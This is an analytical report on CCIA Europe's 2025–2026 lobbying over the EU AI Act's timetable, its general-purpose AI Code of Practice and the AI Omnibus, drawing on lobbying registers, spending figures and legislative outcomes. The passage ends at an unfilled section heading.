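# CCIA Europe's lobbying on the EU AI Act's timetable and its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

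## The association, the AI Act and the Code of Practice

CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade association for technology companies. In a press release of 26 June 2025, *AI Act* (2025), it called on EU leaders to postpone implementation of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, until all the Act's missing elements were in place. In a second release on 10 July, also titled *AI Act* (2025), it called for improvements to the new Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and objected that key measures in the Code went beyond the Act.

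### Who speaks for CCIA in Brussels

CCIA was founded in 1972 and describes itself as an international, not-for-profit trade association. Its main office is in Washington, and it has others in Brussels and the United Kingdom. It lobbies, files briefs in court cases and publishes economic studies. Its members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. The Brussels news agency Agence Europe, in *AI Act*, described the members as large and mainly American digital companies.

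Daniel Friedlaender has run the Brussels office since September 2023, when CCIA (2023) announced his appointment as senior vice president and head of office. He had earlier headed the EU office of the broadcaster Sky. Boniface de Champris, then senior policy manager, was responsible for AI policy. According to Lexxion's short biography, *Boniface de Champris*, he joined in 2023 from a public affairs agency and had previously worked in the European Commission's Legal Service. Advanced Television, in *CCIA Brussels team makes hires and promotions*, later reported his promotion to AI policy lead.

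Alexandre Roure, head of policy and deputy head of office, is senior to him. According to his CCIA staff profile, *Alexandre Roure*, he joined in 2017 from BSA | The Software Alliance, another technology trade group, and oversees the office's advocacy across tech policy. He is not named in either of the 2025 releases. Friedlaender and de Champris both commented on the call for a pause, and only de Champris commented on the Code.

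### The Act and its original timetable

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha describes it as essentially product safety legislation that treats AI systems like products that have to be safe, with duties that increase with the risk.

Prohibited uses, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace, are at the top of the scale. The original Act listed eight, and a 2026 amendment added a ninth, which covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

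The Act allows high-risk systems only under strict conditions. Annex III lists sensitive areas, including recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring. Annex I lists existing product laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices, and AI that forms part of a product covered by these laws can be high-risk too. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must set up risk management, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and ensure that the system is accurate, robust and secure.

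Article 50 requires providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way, and organisations that use AI to produce deepfakes must disclose that they have done so. The code of practice for these duties, on AI-generated content, is separate from the one CCIA Europe criticised in July 2025.

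The rules closest to taking effect that summer concerned general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These are models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products; the large language models behind chatbots are the familiar case. As Smuha recounts, the Commission's first draft of 2021 had no rules for them, and the legislators added some after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Under Article 53, every provider of a GPAI model must:

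- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Article 55 places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. A model is presumed to carry systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its provider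 then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that the model is an exception.

The Act was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Some press reports give a different date for its entry into force. InnovationAus, in *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act*, put it in June 2024, perhaps confusing it with the signing on 13 June. Few duties began when the Act entered into force, because Article 113 sets different start dates for different chapters.

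| Date | What begins under the original Act |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk rules for the areas in Annex III; transparency duties of Article 50; enforcement of the GPAI duties by the AI Office, with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I; deadline for GPAI models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

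The dates for the high-risk rules have changed. The Annex III rules now start on 2 December 2027, according to the amended text that ai-act-law.eu reproduces in *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

The duties on providers of GPAI models took effect a year before the Commission could fine companies for breaching them. A provider that released a new model in September 2025 had to comply at once, but the Commission could not fine it until August 2026. A provider whose model was already on sale in July 2025 had until August 2027 to bring it into line. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

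### What the Code is and who wrote it

Articles 53 and 55 oblige a provider to have a copyright policy or to mitigate systemic risks, but give little detail on what policy or mitigation is sufficient. The legislators left that detail to codes of practice, and Article 56 made the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises GPAI models, responsible for getting them written.

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. The European Commission's counts of the other people involved vary with the date of the document. Its page on the drafting process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists nearly 1,000 participants at the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), released on the code's publication day, gives a figure of over 1,000 stakeholders. A later set of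 questions and answers from the Commission gives over 1,400, with more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Participants came from AI companies, universities, civil society, rightsholders and national governments. Model providers, as the code's main addressees, also had dedicated workshops with the chairs in each drafting round.

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter contains measures for respecting copyright. Both are for all GPAI providers and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with systemic-risk models. CCIA Europe's complaints about the Code's content were mainly about the copyright measures and external evaluation of models.

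Article 56 required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The drafters published a second draft on 19 December 2024 and a third on 11 March 2025, but the final version came out only on 10 July, 23 days before the GPAI duties began. Agence Europe, in *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission*, noted that this was more than two months late. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August, the Commission could have adopted common rules through an implementing act, but providers would have had to wait still longer for details of their duties.

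### What signing brings

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. Under Article 53(4) of the AI Act, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, and a provider that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess. Signatories and non-signatories have the same duties under the Act.

Signing the Code gives a company an easier relationship with its supervisor, the European Commission. In its guidance on signing, the Commission committed to focusing enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it promised them less paperwork and more legal certainty. It must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The AI Office would show early signatories some leniency by treating those that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

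A company can sign individual chapters of the code, but it loses the benefit of signing for the chapters it leaves out. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 other signatories, including Amazon and Google but not Apple or Meta.

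The Commission expects companies that don't sign the Code to report their measures to the AI Office and show how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's measures. It has also warned that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models than signatories. The Code therefore has some influence even on companies that reject it, because the Commission suggests it as a basis for comparison. CCIA Europe nevertheless argued in July 2025 that, unless the Code was improved, signatories would be at a disadvantage compared with non-signatories. Which group faces the greater burden depends on how much the Code requires beyond what a company would have done anyway, and on how strictly the AI Office examines the alternatives.

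It is doubtful that signing the Code gives providers a rebuttable presumption of conformity, under which the authorities assume compliance until someone shows otherwise. The law firm King & Spalding told clients that it does in *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025). However, Article 53(4) attaches that presumption to harmonised standards and uses weaker wording for codes of practice, which providers "may rely on". The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, but that does not make it a standard.

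### Why late guidance and standards matter

Harmonised standards are technical specifications from the European standards bodies that turn general legal requirements into something an engineer can build and test. For example, the Act requires the provider of a CV-sorting tool to ensure that it is accurate, but doesn't specify how to measure accuracy or how much is enough. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. If no standard is available yet, the provider has the same duty but must devise its own method and bear the risk that a regulator later finds it inadequate. It may also have to redo some of the work if a standard arrives after the product is finished.

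The Code fills this role for GPAI models until a standard exists, so its delay mattered even though signing is voluntary. The Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, which gave them about three weeks with the final text. They were also waiting for the Commission's guidelines on when a model counts as general-purpose, when it carries systemic risk, and who counts as its provider. Without these, a company that had modified another firm's model might not have known whether it had any GPAI duties. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July, eight days after CCIA Europe complained that they were missing and 15 days before the rules began to apply.

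Another law firm, DLA Piper, observed in *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act entry into application* that several governments and technology organisations had thought the legislators were moving too fast while the Act was under negotiation, but that many organisations found the guidance too slow in coming once it was law. The two complaints are compatible, since a text agreed in haste needs more explanation afterwards. Still, companies had something to work from in July 2025, because the duties had been public for a year and the third draft of the Code for four months.

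The EU's legislators later accepted that late standards and late preparations by national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". They did so in the second recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law usually called the AI Omnibus. Those standards were for high-risk systems, whose rules were still more than a year away when CCIA Europe asked for a pause. The recital does not mention the Code or the GPAI guidelines.

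## What the association discloses about members, spending and meetings

The main public record of CCIA Europe's lobbying is its entry in the Transparency Register, the EU's database of organisations that try to influence its laws and policies. Registration is voluntary, but according to the register's *Guidelines*, Commissioners and their private offices meet only registered lobbyists, and the European Parliament requires registration before it grants a long-term access pass.

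An organisation with offices in several countries may register only once, so CCIA's Washington and Brussels offices share an entry. The current entry, number 281864052407-46, lists CCIA's latest declared costs, staff and meetings. The figures below come from an earlier entry.

### The earlier register entry

CCIA first registered in September 2011, under the number 15987896534-82. LobbyFacts' *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)* preserves a copy of that entry. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compile the LobbyFacts database from the register. For the 2018 financial year, CCIA declared lobbying costs of €400,000–499,999 and four full-time lobbyists. Five people held Parliament passes, and the total number of meetings with the Commission was 49.

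The costs work out at €100,000 to €125,000 per lobbyist, a plausible amount for salaries, an office and events in Brussels. LobbyFacts attached a warning that they were "extraordinarily high" and might be over-declared. The warning looks automatic, since LobbyFacts also warns on the same page that costs below €10,000 would be improbable, although the association declared at least forty times that amount.

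The 49 meetings reveal little about lobbying on AI. The Commission started publishing its high-level meetings in 2014, and the data on the page end no later than September 2021, only months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. In that entry, CCIA listed copyright, competition, tax, data protection and telecommunications among its subjects, but not AI.

### How to read a register entry

The EU Transparency Register's financial disclosure rules depend on whose interests an organisation represents. Companies and trade associations estimate their spending on EU lobbying and report it as a band, such as €400,000–499,999. Consultancies and law firms name their clients and the revenue from each. Organisations without commercial interests, such as most charities and think tanks, report their whole budget and name any contributor who provides more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the total.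 CCIA is a not-for-profit body, but it counts as commercial because the register classes associations by their members' interests and CCIA represents businesses. It must list its members but need not disclose what each one pays.

The cost estimate should include the share of salaries, rent, events, publications, consultants and membership fees spent on influencing the EU. Lobbying includes position papers, open letters, commissioned research and media campaigns as well as meetings. Work on a press release calling for a pause in the AI Act would count, but CCIA's lawsuits in American courts would not. Staff numbers are in full-time equivalents, so three people who spend 40, 20 and 10 hours a week on lobbying count as 1.75 lobbyists in a 40-hour week.

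The bands make large totals imprecise. Transparency International EU's *Deep pockets open doors* (2024) put the declared spending of almost 13,000 registered organisations at between €1.6 billion and €2.4 billion a year. The figures are also out of date, because each registrant reports on its last closed financial year and has to update its entry only once a year. If CCIA's accounts follow the calendar year, the cost of its June 2025 campaign could not appear in the register before 2026.

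Adding entries together can also count the same money twice. If a company pays €100,000 a year to a trade association that spends 60% of its time on EU lobbying, the company declares €60,000 of the fee as a lobbying cost, and the association declares the same €60,000 when it spends it. The register's rules expressly permit this. But a member's meetings and its own lobbying staff appear only in that member's entry, so even an up-to-date figure for CCIA would cover a small part of what its members do in Brussels.

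The lists of Commission meetings are more dependable than the cost estimates. The Commission's own systems add each registrant's meetings with Commissioners, their private offices and directors-general, so a lobby group can't leave any out. The register's secretariat screens new applications and can ask a registrant to explain how it calculated its costs and staff numbers. Its heaviest penalty is to remove an organisation from the register, ban it from registering again for up to two years, and publish the decision.

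### Members and the question of funding

CCIA publishes a full list of its members. Its homepage in January 2021 named Amazon, BT Group, Cloudflare, eBay, Eventbrite, Facebook (now Meta) and Google, among others, according to an archived copy. Apple, also relevant to AI policy, was added more recently. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, still lists CCIA among its trade associations. Nscale, which builds data centres for training and running AI models, has since joined the European branch.

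At least four members develop general-purpose AI models: Amazon (Nova), Apple (the models behind Apple Intelligence), Google (Gemini) and Meta (Llama). The Act's duties for providers of such models apply directly to these companies. Other members are more likely to build on the models or supply the computing power, and their interests may differ. For example, a company that adds a chatbot to its website benefits when the Act requires the model's developer to hand over documentation.

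Campaigners often describe lobby organisations as "Big Tech-funded". *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), published by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, uses the phrase for a think tank, the Center for Data Innovation. It would fit CCIA in a limited sense, since several of the world's largest technology companies belong to it and trade associations normally rely on their members' fees. But neither the register's rules nor the membership lists show how much of the budget each member contributes. The largest companies may pay most of it, as they would if fees rose with turnover, but that is a guess. Any claim that Google or Meta finances a particular share of CCIA's work in Brussels would need other evidence.

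### What the tech sector spends

The members spend far more on their own lobbying than the association declared in its old entry. In the 2026 league table, which uses register data from 11 May, Meta declared over €10 million a year, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million. All three have increased their spending steeply, so their 2020 figures are a fairer comparison with CCIA's figure for 2018. Calculated from the increases that LobbyControl reports, the 2020 figures were about €4.25 million for Meta, €2 million for Apple and €1.75 million for Amazon. Even Amazon, the lowest of the three, declared roughly four times as much as CCIA had for 2018.

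Published totals for the whole sector differ mainly because they cover different groups. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) gives the highest, €151 million a year, from an earlier study by the same two campaign groups. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch research organisation SOMO, gives a figure for just five companies.

| Coverage | Date | Declared spending per year |
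|---|---|---|
| Whole tech industry | Published October 2025 | €151 million |
| 23 tech companies and associations declaring at least €1 million each | May 2026 | €73 million |
| Ten biggest tech spenders, including the trade association DigitalEurope | Published October 2025 | €49 million |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 2025 | Over €35 million |

The 2026 league leaves out anyone declaring less than €1 million, so the fall from €151 million to €73 million doesn't show that tech companies cut back. The 23 that remain have raised their spending by 57.8% since 2020. Together they spent more than the biggest spenders in finance (€66.75 million), energy (€52 million) and chemicals and agribusiness (€46.5 million). Meta, Amazon and Apple, all CCIA members, account for at least €27 million of the tech total.

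LobbyControl has doubts about the data behind its own league table. It suspects many companies of declaring too little, and cites the food company Danone, which reports a Brussels office and at least 2.5 full-time lobbyists on a budget of under €100,000. It also suspects that trade associations declare only a fraction of what they spend on influencing the EU, by not counting work such as research and advice to members as lobbying. It gives the pesticide association CropLife as an example, and does not accuse CCIA of this. CCIA's 2018 entry looks reasonable by the test LobbyControl applies to Danone.

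Overstated spending has involved far more money than understated spending. After the two groups complained about suspect entries in 2025, the register's secretariat investigated, and declarations worth €47.7 million were changed or removed. Only €2.45 million of this came from organisations that had declared too little, including Nestlé. The rest came from reductions and removed entries. For the 2026 league, the groups excluded 16 entries that seemed implausibly high, which deals with the worst of the problem. They also used the lowest figure in every spending band, so their totals are probably too low, although fees declared by both a company and its association are counted twice, which raises the totals.

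Both groups campaign for a legally binding lobbying register with real sanctions, and for "firewalls" to limit contact between officials and lobbyists for certain industries, including the largest tech companies. This explains some of the language in their reports, which describe parts of EU decision-making as captured by corporate interests. But the companies declared the amounts themselves, and anyone can check them in the existing register.

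### The Irish return

CCIA Europe is registered on Ireland's own lobbying register. Its entry, Lobbying.ie's *Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe)* (2026), gives a registration date of 19 May 2026 and names Daniel Friedlaender as the person responsible. On 4 March that year, CCIA had announced 12 recommendations from the digital sector for Ireland's coming presidency of the Council of the EU, the body in which national governments negotiate EU laws. The country that holds the presidency chairs most of those negotiations, which gives lobbyists a reason to approach its politicians and officials.

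A return on Lobbying.ie records one meeting with James Geoghegan, a member of the lower house of the Irish parliament. The topics were the Digital and AI Omnibus proposals, compliance timelines for businesses, the implementation of the AI Act, and online safety for young people. The return gives no date for the meeting, but the Commission did not publish the omnibus proposals until November 2025. The return also lists between two and five meetings with officials of the Department of Environment, Climate and Communications about telecoms rules, the energy efficiency of data centres and replaceable batteries.

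The return gives much more detail about subject matter than an annual cost band does. It shows that CCIA Europe discussed the Act's timetable with a named politician, and that AI was one of several things on its agenda in Ireland. The return doesn't record what the association asked for or what Geoghegan replied, so it is evidence of access but not of influence.

### Expertise or a second channel

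CCIA Europe's defenders can point out that lobbying is a trade association's job and that CCIA Europe does it openly. It is on the register, its members are public, and its name is on its demands. Officials who write technical rules need to know how companies would apply them, and it is easier to consult one association than dozens of firms. Friedlaender said when welcoming Nscale as a member that its "technical insights will be invaluable" to the association's advocacy. A firm like Nscale also gains a presence in Brussels without matching Amazon's or Meta's budget.

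Critics see the association as a second channel for companies that already have plenty of access. Transparency International EU describes tech companies' lobbying as "multi-layered", and SOMO argues that the largest companies have gone far beyond ordinary contact with policymakers in trying to derail or weaken EU laws. In the first half of 2025, leading up to the call for a pause, tech companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament, or about three per working day in total, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. AI was the most lobbied topic, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), which drew on the same research. Amazon met Commission officials most often, and Meta met the most members of Parliament.

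Associations add considerably to this access. Companies had 40% of the meetings with Commissioners' private offices in 2025 and business associations another 29%, against 16% for NGOs, according to press figures that LobbyControl quotes. A company that belongs to several associations can be represented in its own meetings and in those of each association. The two campaign groups also claim that the Commission's omnibus proposals closely match the demands of CCIA and similar bodies. *CCIA did not respond* reports that the Business and Human Rights Centre invited the association to reply to Corporate Europe Observatory's article on the subject and received no reply.

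The facts fit both descriptions, because an association can supply real expertise and also repeat what its largest members are already telling the Commission. The size of its budget doesn't show which is more accurate. It would be more useful to know how CCIA Europe arrives at its positions, and whether a few large members can outvote or outspend the others, but the EU register does not require an association to disclose this. Its members split over signing the Code of Practice, so the association's view of the Code was not a reliable guide to what each of its largest members would do.

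## The call to pause the AI Act

CCIA Europe published its call for a pause on 26 June 2025, the day the EU's heads of state and government met in Brussels to discuss competitiveness. The duties for general-purpose AI were due to begin 37 days later.

CCIA Europe argued that the EU should postpone the AI Act's dates because key provisions, including the GPAI rules, still lacked guidance and the Commission was about to miss the Act's own deadlines. It said companies couldn't plan for rules whose details didn't exist yet. It wanted the pause to last as long as the necessary standards were late or unavailable, so that the EU could complete the framework and companies would have a fair period in which to adapt.

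The association did not say how long a pause would last. Under its proposal, the start date would depend on when guidance and standards were ready, so a pause might have lasted a few months for one set of rules and years for another. De Champris also wanted the Commission to "pause and simplify", which suggests he hoped for changes to the rules as well as time to prepare for them.

EU leaders could not have moved the dates by themselves. The dates are set in the Act, so changing them required a new law, proposed by the Commission and agreed by the Parliament and the Council. Passing one before 2 August would have required exceptional speed. The law that eventually postponed the high-risk rules took eight months.

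### Where the €3.4 trillion comes from

CCIA Europe warned that a rushed rollout would jeopardise the €3.4 trillion boost that it said the Commission projected AI would give the EU economy by 2030. It cited no Commission document. The same amount and year appear in research that Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), paid for.

Amazon's *Digital transformation can grow EU economy by 2.8 trillion euros* presented a study by the consultancy Public First, which estimated that meeting the EU's 2030 digital targets could generate over €2.8 trillion in gross value added, the value of the goods and services an economy produces. Strand Partners' *Unlocking Europe's AI Potential in the Digital Decade* (2024) then calculated that AI could contribute €600 billion if businesses kept adopting it at the current rate. Amazon said in *AI adoption forecast to unleash €600 billion growth in Europe's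 economy* that this would bring the total impact of "tech adoption" to €3.4 trillion.

If that is where CCIA Europe got its number, it measures the effect of digital technology in general, and AI accounts for less than a fifth of it. The association would also have credited the Commission with an estimate that one of its own members had commissioned. It wouldn't be alone in misreading the total, since the caption of the World Economic Forum's *More than a third of European businesses have adopted AI* attributes the whole 3.4 trillion to AI, in dollars, although it correctly credits AWS. The €600 billion is a forecast of what AI might add if adoption continues at the same pace. It doesn't measure how much a later start for the AI Act would gain or lose.

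### The chief executives' letter

A week later, on 3 July, the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, made a more specific demand. In an open letter, it asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk rules and the GPAI duties, to leave time for simplifying them. According to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025), 46 executives signed, including those of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral. The list on the initiative's website now has 58 names.

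Reports conflict on whether CCIA or its members took part. Tech Defused's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act* counted Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, among the companies behind the letter, but the published list does not include either company or CCIA. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, drew on a Reuters report and described CCIA's lobbying separately from the letter, naming Alphabet, Meta and Apple among its members. Tech Defused probably treated the two campaigns as one.

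The letter showed that support for a delay extended well beyond large American companies. But many signatories, such as the supermarket chain Carrefour and the bank BNP Paribas, mainly use AI rather than develop it, and they have little to gain from pausing duties that require model developers to give them information.

### The Commission's refusal and the case against a pause

On 4 July, the Commission rejected the idea of a pause. "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, according to IAPP. He cited the Commission's legal obligation to keep to the Act's deadlines.

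The refusal did not rule out a delay to the high-risk rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had said in early June that postponing parts of the Act should remain possible if the standards were not ready in time, according to Stieffatre in *CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*. Another spokesperson said that all options remained open for the simplification package due later in the year.

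In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Laura Caroli and Risto Uuk (2025) made the fullest case against delaying the GPAI rules. Caroli had advised a member of the European Parliament for ten years, and Uuk heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that took part in drafting the Code. They argued that companies still had rules to follow despite the Code's late arrival, because the binding duties were in the Act and the Code was only a voluntary aid. Fines were also still a year away.

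Caroli and Uuk also thought the work was manageable. Few companies had systemic-risk models, and many of them had already published safety frameworks under commitments they made at an international summit in Seoul. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched existing practice. Caroli and Uuk saw a larger gap between the Code and existing practice on transparency and copyright, but thought any provider could meet those duties. In their view, a delay would penalise companies that had prepared on time and reduce the legal certainty that CCIA Europe wanted a pause to provide.

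They called the compliance tools ready slightly too early. The Commission published the Code hours after their article appeared and the GPAI guidelines eight days later. Knowing a duty for a year also doesn't tell a company what a regulator will accept as fulfilling it. Still, the missing documents were weeks away, which is weak support for an open-ended pause and weaker support for a two-year one.

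Some politicians took a middle position. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told an IAPP event that a delay was acceptable but that a long one would deprive the law of the momentum it needs to work.

### Late standards and the GPAI duties

CCIA Europe's release combined two separate problems, the lack of harmonised standards for high-risk systems and the lack of a code of practice and guidelines for GPAI models. The late standards were a good reason to postpone the high-risk rules, but they did not affect the GPAI duties due in August 2025. Google, for example, can document how it trained Gemini without a standard for testing the accuracy of a CV-sorting tool.

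Pausing the GPAI duties needs a separate justification, and the Code's lateness justifies only a short delay. The Act's timetable allowed three months between the Code and the start of the duties, but providers got 23 days. Because the Code was ten weeks late, moving the start by the same amount, to about 10 October 2025, would have restored the planned interval. In practice, companies had more time than that because they could not be fined during the first year.

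CCIA Europe's condition for ending the pause was that the missing elements be in place. For GPAI models, the Commission published the Code and the guidelines within a month of the call. That left the request for a fair compliance window, which a short postponement would have met. A pause for model developers would also have made work harder for companies building high-risk products on their models, because those companies need the developers' documentation to prepare for their own duties.

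The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the adopted text of the AI Omnibus, later moved the dates for the high-risk rules but did not amend Article 113(b), which contains the date for the general-purpose AI rules.

### From the pause to the AI Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. If the Commission decided earlier that standards and other support were available, companies would have six months to comply under Annex III and 12 months under Annex I.

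In a press release the same day, *Digital Omnibus* (2025), CCIA Europe welcomed the more realistic timelines but objected to the possible shortening. It also regretted that the proposal left the Act's compute threshold and copyright wording unchanged. Roure called the package "a promising first step".

The variable dates were close to the June formula, since they linked the start of the rules to the arrival of standards. But by January, in its position paper *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026), CCIA Europe called the mechanism "complex and arbitrary" and asked for the Commission's two latest dates to become fixed ones. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and six months is a short time to apply a new technical standard. But fixed dates give up the principle that duties should wait for standards, so the rules will start in December 2027 even if the standards are still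 missing.

In the paper, CCIA Europe also asked for a 12-month grace period for marking AI-generated content and disclosing deepfakes. The Commission had offered six months, only for marking, and only for systems already on the market. CCIA Europe wanted the longer period for new systems too, because the code of practice on AI-generated content would arrive shortly before the duties began. For AI-written text, it wanted no marking duty until effective technical methods existed. If negotiations dragged on, it wanted the Commission to put the new dates into a separate proposal. It no longer asked for a pause of the GPAI duties, which had applied for five months by then.

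Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* called the high-risk delay "the bare minimum" and complained that the negotiators had rejected both the 12-month grace period and the removal of a registration requirement. De Champris saw a "glaring gap" between the rhetoric of simplification and the results. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026), which drew on Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, reported that other businesses were unhappy with the wider simplification drive.

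The Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review noted, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

The following table compares CCIA Europe's main demands with the adopted text.

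| Demand | When CCIA Europe raised it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of the GPAI rules | June 2025 | Refused: the start date of 2 August 2025 stands |
| Fixed high-risk dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | January 2026 | Granted |
| 12-month grace period for marking AI content and disclosing deepfakes, for all systems | January 2026 | Refused: four months, for marking only, and only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
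| Relief for smaller firms extended to all companies | January 2026 | Refused: some of it now covers small mid-caps, which are just above the usual size limit |
| Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on product security, to count under the AI Act | January 2026 | Granted for cybersecurity, where it largely restates an existing rule |
| No registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | May 2026, as a missed opportunity | Refused: registration stays, with less information to enter |

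CCIA Europe ended up with a shorter grace period for marking AI-generated content than the Commission had first offered. It applied to existing generators and ran to 2 December 2026, four months after the duty began. (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gave three months, but the law's recital and the dates both give four.) The law treats text the same way as images and sound. In May the association complained that developers would have "almost no time to comply by 2 August". That was fair for new systems and for organisations publishing deepfakes, but the association overlooked the extra months for existing generators.

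Providers must register in an EU database any system used in an Annex III area that they consider harmless enough to be exempt from the high-risk rules. The entry lets the authorities and the public see that the provider has made this judgement itself. The Commission had proposed abolishing the entry, but the European Parliament and Council called it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and removed only two of the items that a provider must fill in.

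The high-risk delay gives companies more than 16 extra months under Annex III. Under Article 111(2), the rules apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. A CV-sorting tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay on sale indefinitely without complying if its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A later start date means more systems may never have to comply, which is a stronger objection to the pause than the delay alone.

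Critics of the Act were also dissatisfied. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes more cosmetic than real and concluded that the EU had only given itself more time.

### CCIA's influence on the delay

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) gives the most detailed support for the claim that lobbying shaped the Omnibus. It compares the Commission's proposals on data protection and AI with the written demands of technology companies and their associations, and claims a close match. On the delay, it quotes CCIA's request to postpone implementation until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes or standards became available. DigitalEurope had made almost the same request for the high-risk rules,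 and Meta had asked for a pause in the Act. CCIA refused to comment on the analysis, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre, but its refusal is not evidence for either side.

The comparison shows that the industry asked for a delay before the Commission proposed one, but not that the Commission acted because of the request. Both may have been responding to the same problem, since the standards were late and officials had said so. Also, when many organisations submit long lists of demands, almost any proposal to loosen a rule will resemble one of them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl do sometimes distinguish between lobbies. For example, they credit the insurance industry with the decisive push to weaken the rules on automated decisions.

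The order of events also weakens the case that CCIA caused the proposed delay. Poland had raised a possible pause at a meeting of ministers on 5 June 2025, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years. Virkkunen made her remark about postponement that same month, before CCIA Europe's release, and the association itself said that it was "echoing" governments and members of the Parliament. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had made simplification a priority in Brussels, and the chief executives cited him in their letter. The American government was also applying pressure, and Vice President JD Vance had attacked "excessive" EU regulation in February. Given all this pressure, the Commission might well have proposed a delay even if CCIA had stayed silent.

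The high-risk dates, CCIA Europe's clearest success in the table, are poor evidence of its influence for another reason. The Commission proposed them in November, before the association endorsed them in January. The association itself added a request that the dates be fixed. The legislators did fix them, but that alone does not show whose arguments persuaded them.

CCIA Europe mostly failed when it asked for more than the Commission had offered. It wanted to double the grace period, but the Parliament and the Council shortened it. They also kept the registration duty, which the Commission had proposed to drop. This suggests that the industry had more success with the Commission than with the legislators. It is unclear how much of that success was CCIA's, because the demand to end registration that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote came from two other associations, DigitalEurope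 and Dot Europe.

Better evidence would be a demand made only by CCIA that appeared in a draft soon after CCIA met the officials who wrote that draft, or notes in which negotiators cited CCIA's paper as their reason for a change. The switch from variable to fixed dates would be the most promising place to look.

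## The claim that the Code went beyond the Act

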